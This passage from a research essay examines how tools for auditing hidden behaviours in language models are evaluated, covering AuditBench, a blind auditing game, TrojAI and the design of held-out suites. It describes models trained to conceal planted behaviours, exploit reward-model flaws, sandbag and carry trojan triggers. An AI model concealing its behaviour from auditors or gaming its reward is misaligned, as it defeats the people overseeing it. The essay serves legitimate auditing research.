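The logit lens shows the spread most clearly. The table gives the average probability on behaviour-related words at OLMo's final layer, where the two lenses are identical.

| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated DPO | 0% | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| Added DPO, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.98% | 9.5% |
| Added DPO, unmixed | 0% | 0.01% | 20.8% |
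| Conversations, mixed data | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.01% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | left out |

For submarines, the logit lens scores 20 times as high on the model trained on unmixed conversations as on the integrated DPO model, although the two models mention submarines about equally often (75% and 80% of relevant answers). Someone who had tested the logit lens only on the conversation-trained model would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

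The recipe that is easiest to read with the logit lens differs in each column. Documents make the cake facts stand out, but on Italian food they score no higher than most other recipes, and only DPO with mixed data has a sizeable score. Many of the smallest numbers are probably noise, so their order means little. Even so, a builder who wanted a hard test for the logit lens couldn't choose a recipe based on one column and rely on it in another.

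The models' ranking also changed between methods. For Italian food, the integrated model was among the least readable with oracles and steering. The logit lens gave the same model the highest score of the seven, 2.4% at the best layer, but readings at that layer were no higher than the noise. The best layer for steering also depended on the behaviour, with the middle layer working better for Italian food and later layers for submarines.

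Changing the base model sometimes changed the order of the recipes. When the researchers replaced the submarine data, which they had adapted from existing datasets, with wholly synthetic data, the behaviour generally became harder to read with the logit lens and steering. Both sets of models had the same behaviour and expressed it at similar rates, and most descriptions of a recipe would not distinguish between them.

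The order of the training data, by contrast, made little difference, which suggests that the differences between recipes are not just due to chance variation between training runs. However, the researchers tested the effect of order only on the cake facts, which most of their methods could hardly identify, so scores had little room to vary.

Mixing in unrelated data had inconsistent effects. Minder and colleagues found that it weakened the activation trace and sometimes the planted belief too. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made almost no difference in four. This may be because they trained the mixed models for longer to keep the behaviour equally strong. If so, part of the benefit of mixing in Minder and colleagues' results may have come from planting a weaker behaviour.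 Szablewski and colleagues' mixing data also contained many duplicates (about 36% of the original dataset), which may have made mixing a poorer imitation of ordinary training.

### Integrated and distilled models are harder to read

Integrated DPO gave oracles and steering their lowest or second-lowest scores on almost every behaviour, with both base models. The researchers expect behaviours planted even earlier in training to be harder still to detect.

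Distillation had a larger effect. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the trained models but only 16.3% of the time in their students, even though the researchers had tried to match each student's expression rate to its teacher's. The students' average was lower for every behaviour and both base models, by between 5 and 55 points. The teacher's own recipe still mattered:

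| Teacher's recipe | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---:|
| Example conversations | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| DPO of any kind | 5.6% |

Students distilled from models with added DPO scored 6.0% on average, compared with 10.8% for the integrated models themselves. Distillation also takes far less compute, because it doesn't require rerunning a stage of the original training.

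A distilled student learns from example conversations, as does a model made with one of the more readable recipes, but the student's examples use answers written by a teacher model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planting data has an unnatural style that leaves a signature in the model. The teacher expresses the behaviour in its normal writing style, so the student doesn't inherit the signature. If they are right, knowing that a model was "trained on conversations" isn't enough to predict how readable it will be.

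The experiments establish that the training recipe can change a tool's score several times over when the behaviour and its strength stay nearly the same. I see no reason why that would stop being true in larger models, though the size of the effect could be very different. The scores themselves are not good estimates of how tools will do on frontier models. The models tested have about a billion parameters, which is probably too few for sophisticated behaviour, and a fondness for submarines is a poor stand-in for deception. The integrated recipe changes only one stage of training. All the students had teachers from a different base model, and the researchers tested the full set of students only with activation oracles.

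### When damage lowers a tool's score

A crudely made test model doesn't always flatter the tools, because some of them may work less well on a damaged model. Wang and colleagues propose checking each model organism against its original on several measures besides the planted behaviour:

- How often the behaviour appears when it should, and how often it appears when the trigger is absent.
- General knowledge, using a multiple-choice test called MMLU.
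- Chat quality, using a set of open-ended questions called MT-Bench.
- Natural reasoning, meaning whether an AI judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's.
- Natural activations, meaning how few of the words decoded from the activation difference relate to the planted behaviour.

They rescale most of these so that 1 means the model is indistinguishable from its original. For reasoning, the score is 2 × (1 − the judge's accuracy). This gives 1 if the judge is right half the time, which is what guessing would achieve, and 0 if the judge is always right.

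Wang and colleagues first applied the measures to Pando, an existing suite in which each model has a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car. A simple rule might be to recommend any car from 2010 or earlier. Pando's builders had trained the models using SFT on answers of only "yes" or "no". Wang's team trained new versions of 80 of these models with DPO, requiring each to follow its rule at least 95% of the time.

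The original versions kept about 86% of the base model's chat quality and scored 47% on natural reasoning, while the new versions averaged about 94% and 88%. One original model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, so an auditor who relied on asking would have learned nothing.

The researchers then ran nine methods of recovering the rules on both versions of each model. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Together, the four measures explained 25% of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the complexity of the rule explained. An attribution method called circuit tracing showed a similar but less stable link. The other methods, including one that prompted the model to finish a sentence explaining its answer, showed no reliable link. Very few of the words decoded from either version's activation difference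 related to the car rules, so a stronger trace can't easily explain why the logit lens improved.

The same study shows why it is important to compare two versions of the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the original models, nearly every method seemed to work better on models that had kept more of their abilities. The same was true of a baseline that saw ten of the model's decisions but had no access to the model itself, which the model's condition could not explain. The pattern arose because simple rules are easier to guess and planting them does less damage to the model. Once the researchers accounted for how simple each rule was, the correlations almost disappeared. Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids the problem, because the rule is the same in both.

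Their other evidence comes from 19 of the models with cake, food and submarine behaviours. In these models, logit lens scores had rank correlations of 0.76 with general knowledge, 0.61 with chat quality and 0.58 with natural reasoning. The correlations compare models only with others that have the same behaviour. With so few models, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for the 0.76 correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.92.

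There are several reasons not to rely heavily on that correlation. It applies only when the logit lens is used on the model by itself. The correlation is 0.16 when the lens is applied to the difference from the original model, and slightly negative for activation oracles. Most of the relationship also comes from the contrast between DPO and SFT. A randomly chosen DPO model scored higher than a randomly chosen SFT model 90% of the time on general knowledge and 96% of the time on the logit lens. Damage could be the cause, but so could any other difference between the two training objectives. The scores are also tiny. When Szablewski and colleagues used the logit lens on these models without a reference, it never put even 0.1% of the probability on relevant words.

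The Pando result is better evidence, since all 80 models made the same switch from SFT to DPO and the logit lens's score still rose most where the model had recovered most. But Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. Their technique of multiplying a finished adapter by a number below 1, which moves the model back toward its original, could support a cleaner test. In one of their models, which recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, shrinking the adapter to 80% left the bias about as frequent while other abilities recovered. Scoring a tool before and after such a change would test whether the damage affects its score, while keeping the training objective and, within limits, the strength of the behaviour constant.

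Results from their own suite of 163 medical models suggest that damage has no consistent effect. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with an age or gender bias, it revealed less about those with better chat quality (−0.49 for age and −0.40 for gender). The models only had to show their bias above a minimum rate, so differences in the strength of the bias may explain some of these correlations.

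### AuditBench's four recipes

AuditBench measures something closer to a real audit, because an investigator agent has to use the tool and name the behaviour. On the corrected models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that average success across tools was highest, at 51.3%, when models learned their behaviour from documents and had SFT concealment training. It was lowest, at 22.2%, when they learned it from conversations and had KTO concealment training. All four recipes cover the same 14 behaviours, so the difference can't come from some recipes having easier behaviours.

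The builders intended part of that fall, since KTO teaches a model to admit less. But the tools' scores didn't all fall by the same amount. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and in 82.6% of runs on those with KTO, so better concealment hardly affected it. Its overall rate was 58.0%, with each recipe weighted equally, so it averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models.

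On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool beat plain prompting by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than using no tool. The white-box tools had helped on the easiest recipe but did not help on these models.

Some successes carried over. Plain prompting rarely exposes the habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with SFT concealment. A tool that works this well on both kinds of data is probably not relying on quirks of either kind, at least for this behaviour.

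### Reading a table of tools by recipes

A table with a row for each tool and a column for each recipe shows more than either set of averages. This one is invented:

| | Documents | Conversations | DPO | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompting | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Tool A | 55% | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| Tool B | 90% | 33% | 21% | 48% |

Tool A and plain prompting both score 20 points lower with DPO than with documents, so the models in the last column are harder to audit, whether because they hide their behaviour better or because they show it less often. Tool A scores 15 points above plain prompting in every column, so an auditor deciding whether to use it doesn't need to know how the behaviour got into the model.

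Tool B's uplift is 50 points on documents, 3 on conversations and 1 on DPO. That is 35 points higher than tool A's on documents, but 12 points lower on conversations and 14 lower on DPO. Which tool is better depends on the recipe, and an auditor examining a real model doesn't know which recipe's results, if any, apply.

Statisticians call this an interaction. For two tools and two recipes, it is

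(B₁ − A₁) − (B₂ − A₂)

where the letters stand for the tools' success rates and the numbers for the recipes. Between documents and conversations, the interaction is 35 − (−12) = 47 points. If it were zero, the two tools would always fall by the same amount, and their order could never change. A large interaction matters even if the order stays the same, because a tool whose lead shrinks from 30 points to 2 may no longer be worth its cost.

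Comparing percentages can produce a misleading interaction when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, because tools have less room to differ. It is safer to compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of 60% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a lead of 10% to 7% multiplies them by about 1.5 too. The tool has helped about as much in both cases, though the second lead is only 3 percentage points rather than 10.

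The advantage of scaffolded text completion depends on the recipe, even after accounting for different starting rates. On AuditBench's easiest recipe, plain prompting succeeded in 40.2% of runs and the tool in 86.6%, which multiplies the odds of success by almost 10. The same improvement would raise a starting rate of 22%, the average for the hardest recipe, to about 73%. The actual gain on that recipe was no more than 2 percentage points.

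### What the average hides

In the invented table, tool A scores higher in two of the three columns, but tool B has the better average because the document-training column contributes 50 points of uplift. An auditor who chose by the average would be assuming that document training resembles whatever happened to the model under investigation.

An average also depends on how many models of each kind the suite's builders chose to include. If the document recipe accounted for only a fifth of the models and the other recipes for two fifths each, A would score higher, at 43% to about 40%.

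AuditBench's headline figure for scaffolded text completion has the same weakness. The uplift averages 22.5 points, but it ranges from about 46 on the easiest recipe to 2 or fewer on the hardest. Half of the suite's models learned from documents because the builders crossed two kinds of data with two kinds of concealment. That was a sensible experimental design, but it doesn't estimate how often real models acquire behaviours from documents. If the builders had made only the conversation-trained half, the suite's best tool would have scored about 31%, less than plain prompting's average over the full suite.

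## Designing a held-out suite of test models

A held-out suite is a set of test models that a tool's builders learn nothing from until the tool is finished. The drop in the tool's score from the models they worked with to the held-out ones estimates one or more of the three gaps, depending on how the two sets of models differ.

### What to hold out

| What is new in the held-out models | Gap it helps to measure | What may still be the same |
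|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Reuse gap | Recipe, base model, building team |
| Training data, objective or concealment | Recipe gap | Base model, building team |
| Base model | Recipe gap | Data, building team |
| Building team | Recipe gap, including habits nobody listed | Somebody still planted the behaviour |
| Date of construction | Reuse gap, including contamination | Anything the pipeline kept |

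Changing several of these at once combines the gaps into a single drop in score. Suppose a builder developed a tool on Llama models trained on documents, and the held-out suite uses Qwen models with new behaviours planted by DPO. If the tool scores 20 points lower on the held-out suite, that drop is the sum of the reuse gap and the recipe gap. A third group, Llama models trained on documents to have the same new behaviours, would separate the two. The drop from the builder's own suite to this group estimates the reuse gap, and any further drop on the Qwen models estimates the recipe gap.

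Splitting a suite at random by model, rather than by behaviour, can leave few new behaviours in the held-out set. AuditBench has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. If they were split randomly into halves, on average fewer than one behaviour would be missing from the development half, so nearly every held-out model would have a behaviour that the builder had already studied.

Testing on a new base model measures something slightly different, because many white-box tools work with only one base model. A sparse autoencoder trained on Llama's activations doesn't work on Qwen's, so the builder has to train another. The test therefore measures how good the method for making the tool is, which may be what other auditors most want to know.

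Having different teams build the test models is useful because a team's recipe includes habits that nobody writes down. In the 2025 auditing game, one team noticed the invented names Carlos Mendoza and Jenna Wright in a training sample and searched the rest of the data for them. The search found a different Carlos Mendoza in one of the synthetic documents that explained the model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues attributed the repeated name to the AI that wrote the data, which kept choosing the same few names. A second team that used the same AI to write its documents could easily reproduce this clue, so a thorough separation would change the AI as well as the team.

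To protect against contamination, researchers would ideally choose the held-out behaviours after the tool is finalised and after the agent's training data cutoff.

None of this measures the planting gap, though some test models come closer than others. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) includes a model trained only to give the names of former German cities when asked for a place related to a number. The model began to volunteer German nationalist and Nazi-era history, which its fine-tuning data never mentioned. Nobody demonstrated that behaviour to the model, but it still came from narrow fine-tuning, so a tool that finds it could be relying on the traces such training leaves.

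### AuditBench's development set

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. These had six behaviours, each planted with conversations and with documents, and all had SFT concealment. The suite therefore divides into four groups:

| | SFT concealment | KTO concealment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six behaviours used in development | 12 models (development set) | 12 models |
| Eight other behaviours | 16 models | 16 models |

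Only 32 of the 44 remaining models have behaviours the builders didn't use in development. The other 12 repeat the six development behaviours with a different kind of concealment. Comparing the two groups with SFT concealment would estimate the reuse gap, because both kinds of planting data appear in each group. Comparing across a row would estimate how much of the recipe gap comes from concealment.

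Sheshadri and colleagues publish results for every model, so anyone can make these comparisons, but the comparisons will be very rough. If a tool's uplift varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between an average over six behaviours and an average over eight has a standard error of 16 points.

The division does help in interpreting individual results. One of AuditBench's two case studies concerns a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. That model is in the development set, which the builders had used to choose the autoencoder's filter. In the other case study, scaffolded user sampling succeeded on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. The builders hadn't used that behaviour in development, so this success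 is better evidence that a tool works on behaviours its builders didn't have in mind.

Like the 12, all 44 models are adapted from the same Llama model, play PRISM-4 and were trained on data that Claude models wrote. The same investigator agent audits them all, and the same kind of AI judge marks its guesses. A tool that depends on any of these shared features could do equally well on all four groups.

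The separation also applied only to the suite's own builders. They have released the models, the training data and the pipeline code, so anyone can develop a tool on all 56 models. Whether the suite is held out therefore depends on the tool. AuditBench is a fair test of new behaviours for a tool that was finished before its builder saw the suite, at least on the first run, but it is much weaker evidence for a tool whose builder has spent a month reading AuditBench transcripts. An outside group could fix this fairly easily by using the released pipeline to plant new behaviours and keeping them secret.

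### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues used a stricter arrangement for their single model. A "red team" trained it, and four "blue teams" investigated it without being told what the red team had done. The red team then graded their reports. To pass, a team had to explain that the model behaved oddly because it was exploiting flaws in reward models, and identify more than 90% of those flaws.

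The organisers wanted to score each team on how long it took to discover that the model knew about the fictional flaws, but telling the teams this would have revealed that there was one key discovery to make. They also banned shortcuts that wouldn't be available in a real audit, such as comparing the altered training data with Anthropic's real data.

The organisers had planned for one team with sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, a member in New York found the synthetic documents by 10:49, before most of the California members were awake. The organisers then split the team in two, with everyone who had seen the solution in one group, so that one person's success wouldn't end the test for all the others.

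The same problem prevents the players from auditing the model again. Marks and colleagues later studied eight auditing techniques on it, but by then they knew its hidden objective. They could show that certain searches exposed the objective, but not whether an auditor who didn't know it would have thought of those searches. A new game needs a new model or new people, and few people have the necessary skills.

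AI agents solve only part of this problem. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, but the person who improves its tools remembers them, so the agent's instructions may reflect what that person learned.

Secrecy can prevent a reuse gap, but it can't stop auditors from finding artefacts of how someone built the model, either in the model itself or in its data. Despite the barrier, one team made progress partly because the red team had failed to remove some distinctive tags from 44 of about 70,000 training samples.

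### Sequestered models in TrojAI

TrojAI is the longest-running test of this kind that the sources describe. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the programme in 2019 to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), research teams built detectors that estimated the probability that a model contained a trojan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built most of the test models and scored the detectors.

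Each round had a public training set of clean and trojaned models, a secret test set and a further holdout set. A submission went through these steps:

1. The team packaged its detector as a self-contained file and uploaded it.
2. If the team wanted to look for software faults, NIST could first run the detector on a few public models, so that debugging revealed nothing about the secret ones.
3. NIST ran the detector on the test set inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score on a leaderboard.
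4. The team had to wait before submitting again.
5. NIST also ran the best detectors on the holdout set.

The organisers wanted to evaluate automatic tools, so they decided against sending the test models to the teams, who might have solved the problem by hand.

After a 2021 round on image classifiers, NIST checked whether teams had fitted their detectors to the secret test models through repeated submissions. It compared the detectors' scores on the public training models, the test models and a holdout set. Scores on the test models were not clearly better than scores on the holdout set, which suggests that repeated submissions had done little harm, though the evidence comes from a few teams in one round. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the other two sets, which is ordinary overfitting. One team's early submissions did very well on the training models and badly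 elsewhere, and its next submission improved on the secret models but got worse on the public ones.

When NIST ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, the detectors often did much worse. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's did well in the February 2021 round but not on models from the two earlier rounds. A third team's later detectors generalised better, so the weakness was not inevitable. The rounds differed in several ways, and each detector had trained on its own round's models, so these drops have several causes. But the Deepfake Detection Challenge showed the same pattern.

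Auditing suites could copy most of this, but network access is a complication. TrojAI's detectors ran offline, while AuditBench's investigator is a commercial Claude model that normally runs on its developer's servers. The suite's organisers would have to provide the investigator themselves and prevent submitted tools from sending anything back to their builders.

### Separate suites for improving, choosing and judging

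A single held-out suite stops being a clean test once someone uses it to choose between tools. Chen, Wen and Kirchner dealt with this problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents were trying to fix models rather than audit them, but their methods could also have been tuned to the evaluation.

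For each kind of behaviour, the researchers used three layers of tests:

- The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.
- The researchers concealed another benchmark from the agents, and used it to choose among the leading methods.
- They tested the chosen method with Petri, the automated probing agent, and on larger models. They didn't use either result to choose a method.

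Selecting the method that scores best on the concealed benchmark biases that score, so Chen and colleagues report the concealed score of whichever method did best on the visible benchmarks. That method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behaviour. The methods chosen for the final test also beat the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits.

When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the method they developed did not generalise. This is a good reason to develop auditing tools on several small suites made by different recipes instead of one large suite. The evidence is indirect, since a benchmark of deception questions is quite different from a suite of model organisms.

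Their scoring rule also discourages narrow solutions. They combined the visible benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. In the invented table of tools and recipes in the previous section, tool A had an uplift of 15 points on all three recipes, while tool B had uplifts of 50, 3 and 1. The ordinary averages are 15 and 18, which favour B. The geometric means are 15 and about 5, which favour A. (A tool with a negative uplift on any recipe would have to score zero.)

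The agents tried about 150 scored methods for each kind of behaviour, and Chen and colleagues warn that this biases the best visible score upwards. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour. If tool building becomes this cheap, organisers will have to assume that hundreds of tools have been fitted to every visible suite.

### Tools that learn from planted behaviours

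Some auditing tools learn directly from model organisms, which makes it much harder to decide what counts as held out. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) present one such method, diff interpretation tuning, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 models, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They trained a low-rank adapter on 4,660 of these models to make each one name its topic, and tested it on the other 100. They then did the same with models trained on invented news stories, where the adapter had to recover the headline. An AI judge graded the answers from 1 to 5.

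| Version of Qwen3 4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on news stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| With the adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The topic adapter's score of 4.76 is an excellent held-out result by the usual standard, since none of the 100 models or their topics appeared in its training, but the adapter was almost useless on the other task. It still scored 4.58 or more when an invisible character replaced the secret code, and it also worked on models with higher-rank adapters. Testing each change separately was the only way to learn which ones matter.

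Shenoy and colleagues trained their introspection adapters on a wider range of models, and AuditBench was a much more demanding test of them. The training models had not been through anything like AuditBench's concealment training, and most learned from text written by Llama, whereas AuditBench used text written by Claude. But the training and test models were all low-rank adaptations of the same Llama model, and three of the researchers had also worked on AuditBench. The shared base model is unavoidable because an introspection adapter works only with the base model it was made for. The shared researchers are not a sign of cheating, but people who work on both a tool and its test may make similar choices without noticing.

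The choice of training models can also connect a tool to its test models, though less obviously. Shenoy and colleagues had eight categories of training models available. For AuditBench, they used an adapter trained on six of them, because that mix performed best overall. For two British models that deliberately underperform, they used a different adapter, trained partly on examples of this behavior, because it improved the results on those models. If they made such choices by looking at the test results, the test models partly served as a validation set. Choosing between a few mixes could explain a small lead but not a large one.

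The adapter's lead on AuditBench may well be small. Its 59% success rate was 6 points above the next best tool's, but scaffolded text completion now reaches 58.0% on the corrected models. The 59% and 58.0% figures may come from different versions of the suite, so someone would have to run the adapter on the corrected models to settle which is better.

Kutsyk and Zieliński independently tested a released introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but zero for one that switches entirely to French. It was also 100% for a model that formats its answers as a computer terminal, and close to zero for one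 that phrases its answers as requests for cooperation.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to work out which of these models the tool had been trained on. If its creators used their published default settings, the training set included the models that insert French phrases and imitate a terminal, the two with perfect scores, but not the model that asks for cooperation. Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm that the creators had used those settings, so they don't claim to know whether any particular model was included. Still, when they changed only the settings of the low-rank adapter that planted the French phrases, the tool's hit rate fell from near-perfect to almost nothing. The behaviour was the same, which suggests that the tool depended on details of how the model learned it.

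Their own tool, the stabilised adapter for self-report (SAR), avoids overlapping training sets. It trains a new adapter for each model under audit, using only that model and its fine-tuning data, so the training includes no other planted behaviours that could overlap with the test. Its average hit rate across the eight models was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. But the auditor needs the fine-tuning data, which isn't always available.

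SAR can still be tuned in the ordinary way. For the model that learned the German city names, Kutsyk and Zieliński changed how they calculated SAR's baseline for normal behaviour, because the usual calculation cancelled out part of the signal. They disclose the change and give a general rule for when to make it. But they made it in response to one of the eight test models, so the score on that model doesn't show how well a method fixed in advance would do.

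The builders of any trained tool should therefore do more than state that the test models were held out. They should publish a list of the training models and say whether any training behaviour resembles a test behaviour in meaning, whether the training and test models share recipes and base models, and whether they used test results to choose the training mix. Such a list would have settled the uncertainty about the introspection adapter in a few minutes.

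### How many behaviours a suite needs

Suppose the builders want to know whether a tool's uplift is 10 points lower on new behaviours than on those they worked with. Assume that uplift varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the builders want an 80% chance of detecting the loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of behaviours needed on each side is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.1² ≈ 141

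The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Halving the loss to be detected quadruples the required number.

| Loss in uplift to detect | Behaviours on each side |
|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 564 |
| 10 points | 141 |
| 20 points | 35 |
| 30 points | 16 |

Comparing two suites the size of AuditBench could reliably detect only a loss of about 32 points or more. Enlarging only the held-out suite has limited value. If the builders worked with fewer than 71 behaviours, even an unlimited number of new ones wouldn't make a 10-point loss reliably detectable, because the average on the builders' suite would be too uncertain.

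The calculation also assumes enough runs per behaviour for random variation between runs to average out. With only 16 runs per behaviour with the tool and 16 without, and the same variation between runs as in the earlier calculations, the number of behaviours required rises from 141 to about 166.

A recipe gap is easier to measure because researchers can plant the same behaviours with both recipes. If a tool's uplifts under the two recipes have a correlation of 0.8 across behaviours, about 28 behaviours are enough to detect a 10-point loss. If the correlation is 0.5, it takes about 71. The number needed is uncertain because results from different recipes suggest that the correlation may be low for some tools.

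Splitting AuditBench's 14 behaviours into two groups of seven would make only losses of at least 45 points detectable. Giving each of its 56 models a different behaviour would allow two groups of 28, enough to detect a 22-point loss. A suite's builders could assign recipes to behaviours at random, so that no recipe was deliberately given easier behaviours. This design would lose the clean comparison between recipes, which was one of AuditBench's main contributions, so it may be best to plant a few dozen behaviours with two recipes each and the rest with only one.

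At AuditBench's rates, 166 new behaviours would require about 6.6 million synthetic documents, or about a million conversations. Measuring one tool's uplift on both sides would take about 10,600 agent runs, slightly fewer than AuditBench used to compare 13 configurations. This would be expensive but possible for a large laboratory. Finding 166 behaviours that differ in substance is probably harder. Goel and colleagues had thousands of topics, but every model had the same kind of behaviour, a fondness for something. For most purposes, an auditor would learn less from a thousand such models than from a few dozen with quite different hidden behaviours.

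### Limiting access and renewing the suite

Most groups won't be able to build suites this large, so they will have to limit access to smaller ones. The Ladder and Thresholdout need far more test items than any auditing suite has. A simpler policy is to accept only finished tools, score each one once, and return only a single score or a pass/fail result. The organisers would withhold the transcripts, because they reveal the test models' behaviours. Builders would lose their best guide to why a tool failed, but they could still read unlimited transcripts from the development models.

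Builders could also be required to freeze a version of their auditing tool before the test and state how much better it should be than the previous one. Chen and colleagues did something similar with agents. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, and a separate AI monitor checked the paper against the code. Any change to the code required a new approval.

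Every suite eventually stops being a reliable held-out test, through reuse or leaks. TrojAI dealt with this by replacing its models regularly. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 20 dated rounds from June 2020 to April 2024, before the programme turned to removing trojans. Test models from finished rounds could then help other researchers. For example, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* is a public record of the 144 models that made up the second round's secret test set. An auditing suite could likewise serve first as a final test, then as a way to choose between tools, and finally as public development material.

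TrojAI also planned for detectors to be reused after the round they were built for. Each detector was a single file that NIST could store and run again. For an official result, the detector also had to come with a way to retrain it on a new population of similar models. Without such a rule, a suite with a new base model would exclude introspection adapters and sparse autoencoders, since only their builders could adapt them. Running old tools on the new suite also gives researchers a baseline for the new scores, which helps when they try to explain a drop.

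If a suite's test models are replaced over time, it is essential to say which version of the suite each score comes from. The uncertainty about introspection adapters and scaffolded text completion arose after a single correction to AuditBench, and regular replacement would create many more such cases.

### Equal tuning before comparison

Even on a secret suite, one tool may do better than another only because its builders have spent more time on similar models, as AuditBench's builders had.

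Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the remedy of equal preparation more widely for language models in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. For each of 24 benchmarks, they gave 61 models the same fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data before testing them on it. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.76 with this fine-tuning, up from 0.52 without it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

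The researchers excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, so the method may work less well in general. The method measures what a model can achieve after preparation, so they still recommend ordinary testing for models that people will use as they are.

The organisers would release a small development set of models made with the new suite's recipe and give every tool builder the same budget for adapting to it. They would then score all the tools on secret behaviours planted in the same way. The budget should limit model runs and computing time as well as the number of test models, because a builder with an automated search can learn far more from the same 12 models than one working by hand.

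How useful the result is depends on who will use the tool. A company that audits its customers' fine-tunes can plant behaviours in similar models and adapt its tools to them, so it should compare tools after equal tuning. An auditor who faces a new frontier model has no development set that resembles it and must use the tool largely unadapted. That auditor would learn more from the scores of unadapted tools on a recipe none of their builders had worked with.

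## Telling tuning apart from harder test models and chance

Suppose an auditing tool succeeds in 60% of runs on the suite of test models its builders worked with, but in only 38% of runs on a new suite. The builders may have tuned the tool to the old models, but the drop could have several other causes.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The builders fitted the tool to the old models | Run earlier versions of the tool on both suites and see whether the gap grew |
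| The new models are harder to audit | Run an agent that nobody tuned on both suites |
| The new suite happens to contain difficult behaviours | Calculate the standard error across behaviours |
| Planting did more damage to the new models | Test their general abilities |
| The two suites' builders discarded different kinds of model | Run the tool on the discarded models too |
| The agent, the judge or the software has changed | Rerun the old suite with the current versions |

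*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that planting a behaviour in a model can damage it in unrelated ways, and Wang and colleagues found signs that such damage makes the logit lens less effective. A crudely made suite of test models could therefore lower a tool's score even if nobody had tuned the tool.

### Comparing the fall with an untuned agent's

The most useful single check is to run an untuned reference agent on both suites. Suppose an agent that can only send messages succeeds in 40% of runs on the old suite and 30% on the new one. The part of the tool's fall that the agent doesn't share is

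(60 − 38) − (40 − 30) = 12 points

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. The result equals the fall in uplift, from 20 points to 8. If the new models are equally hard for both, difficulty explains 10 points of the tool's fall but not the other 12.

The calculation depends on the choice of reference. If researchers refined the reference agent's instructions on the old suite, its score there is also inflated, so subtracting its drop in score hides some of the tuning. The reference and the tool may also have different weaknesses. Better concealment training could hurt a question-asking agent more than a tool that reads weights. A recipe that leaves fainter traces in a model's activations could hurt a white-box tool without affecting the agent, and the calculation would then count the whole effect as unshared. That effect reflects a real weakness in the tool, but it doesn't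 show that the builders overfitted it. An early or off-the-shelf version of the same kind of tool is a better reference for detecting overfitting.

The 12 points could also be chance. If each suite has 14 behaviours, and uplift varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is

0.3 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points. The 95% interval runs from −10 to 34 points, so the result settles nothing. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, it would take about 98 behaviours on each side to detect a 12-point effect reliably.

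A standard deviation of 0.3 is in line with how much individual tools vary on AuditBench. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of Petri's conversations, its success rate rose by 37 points on deference to users and fell by 36 on animal welfare.

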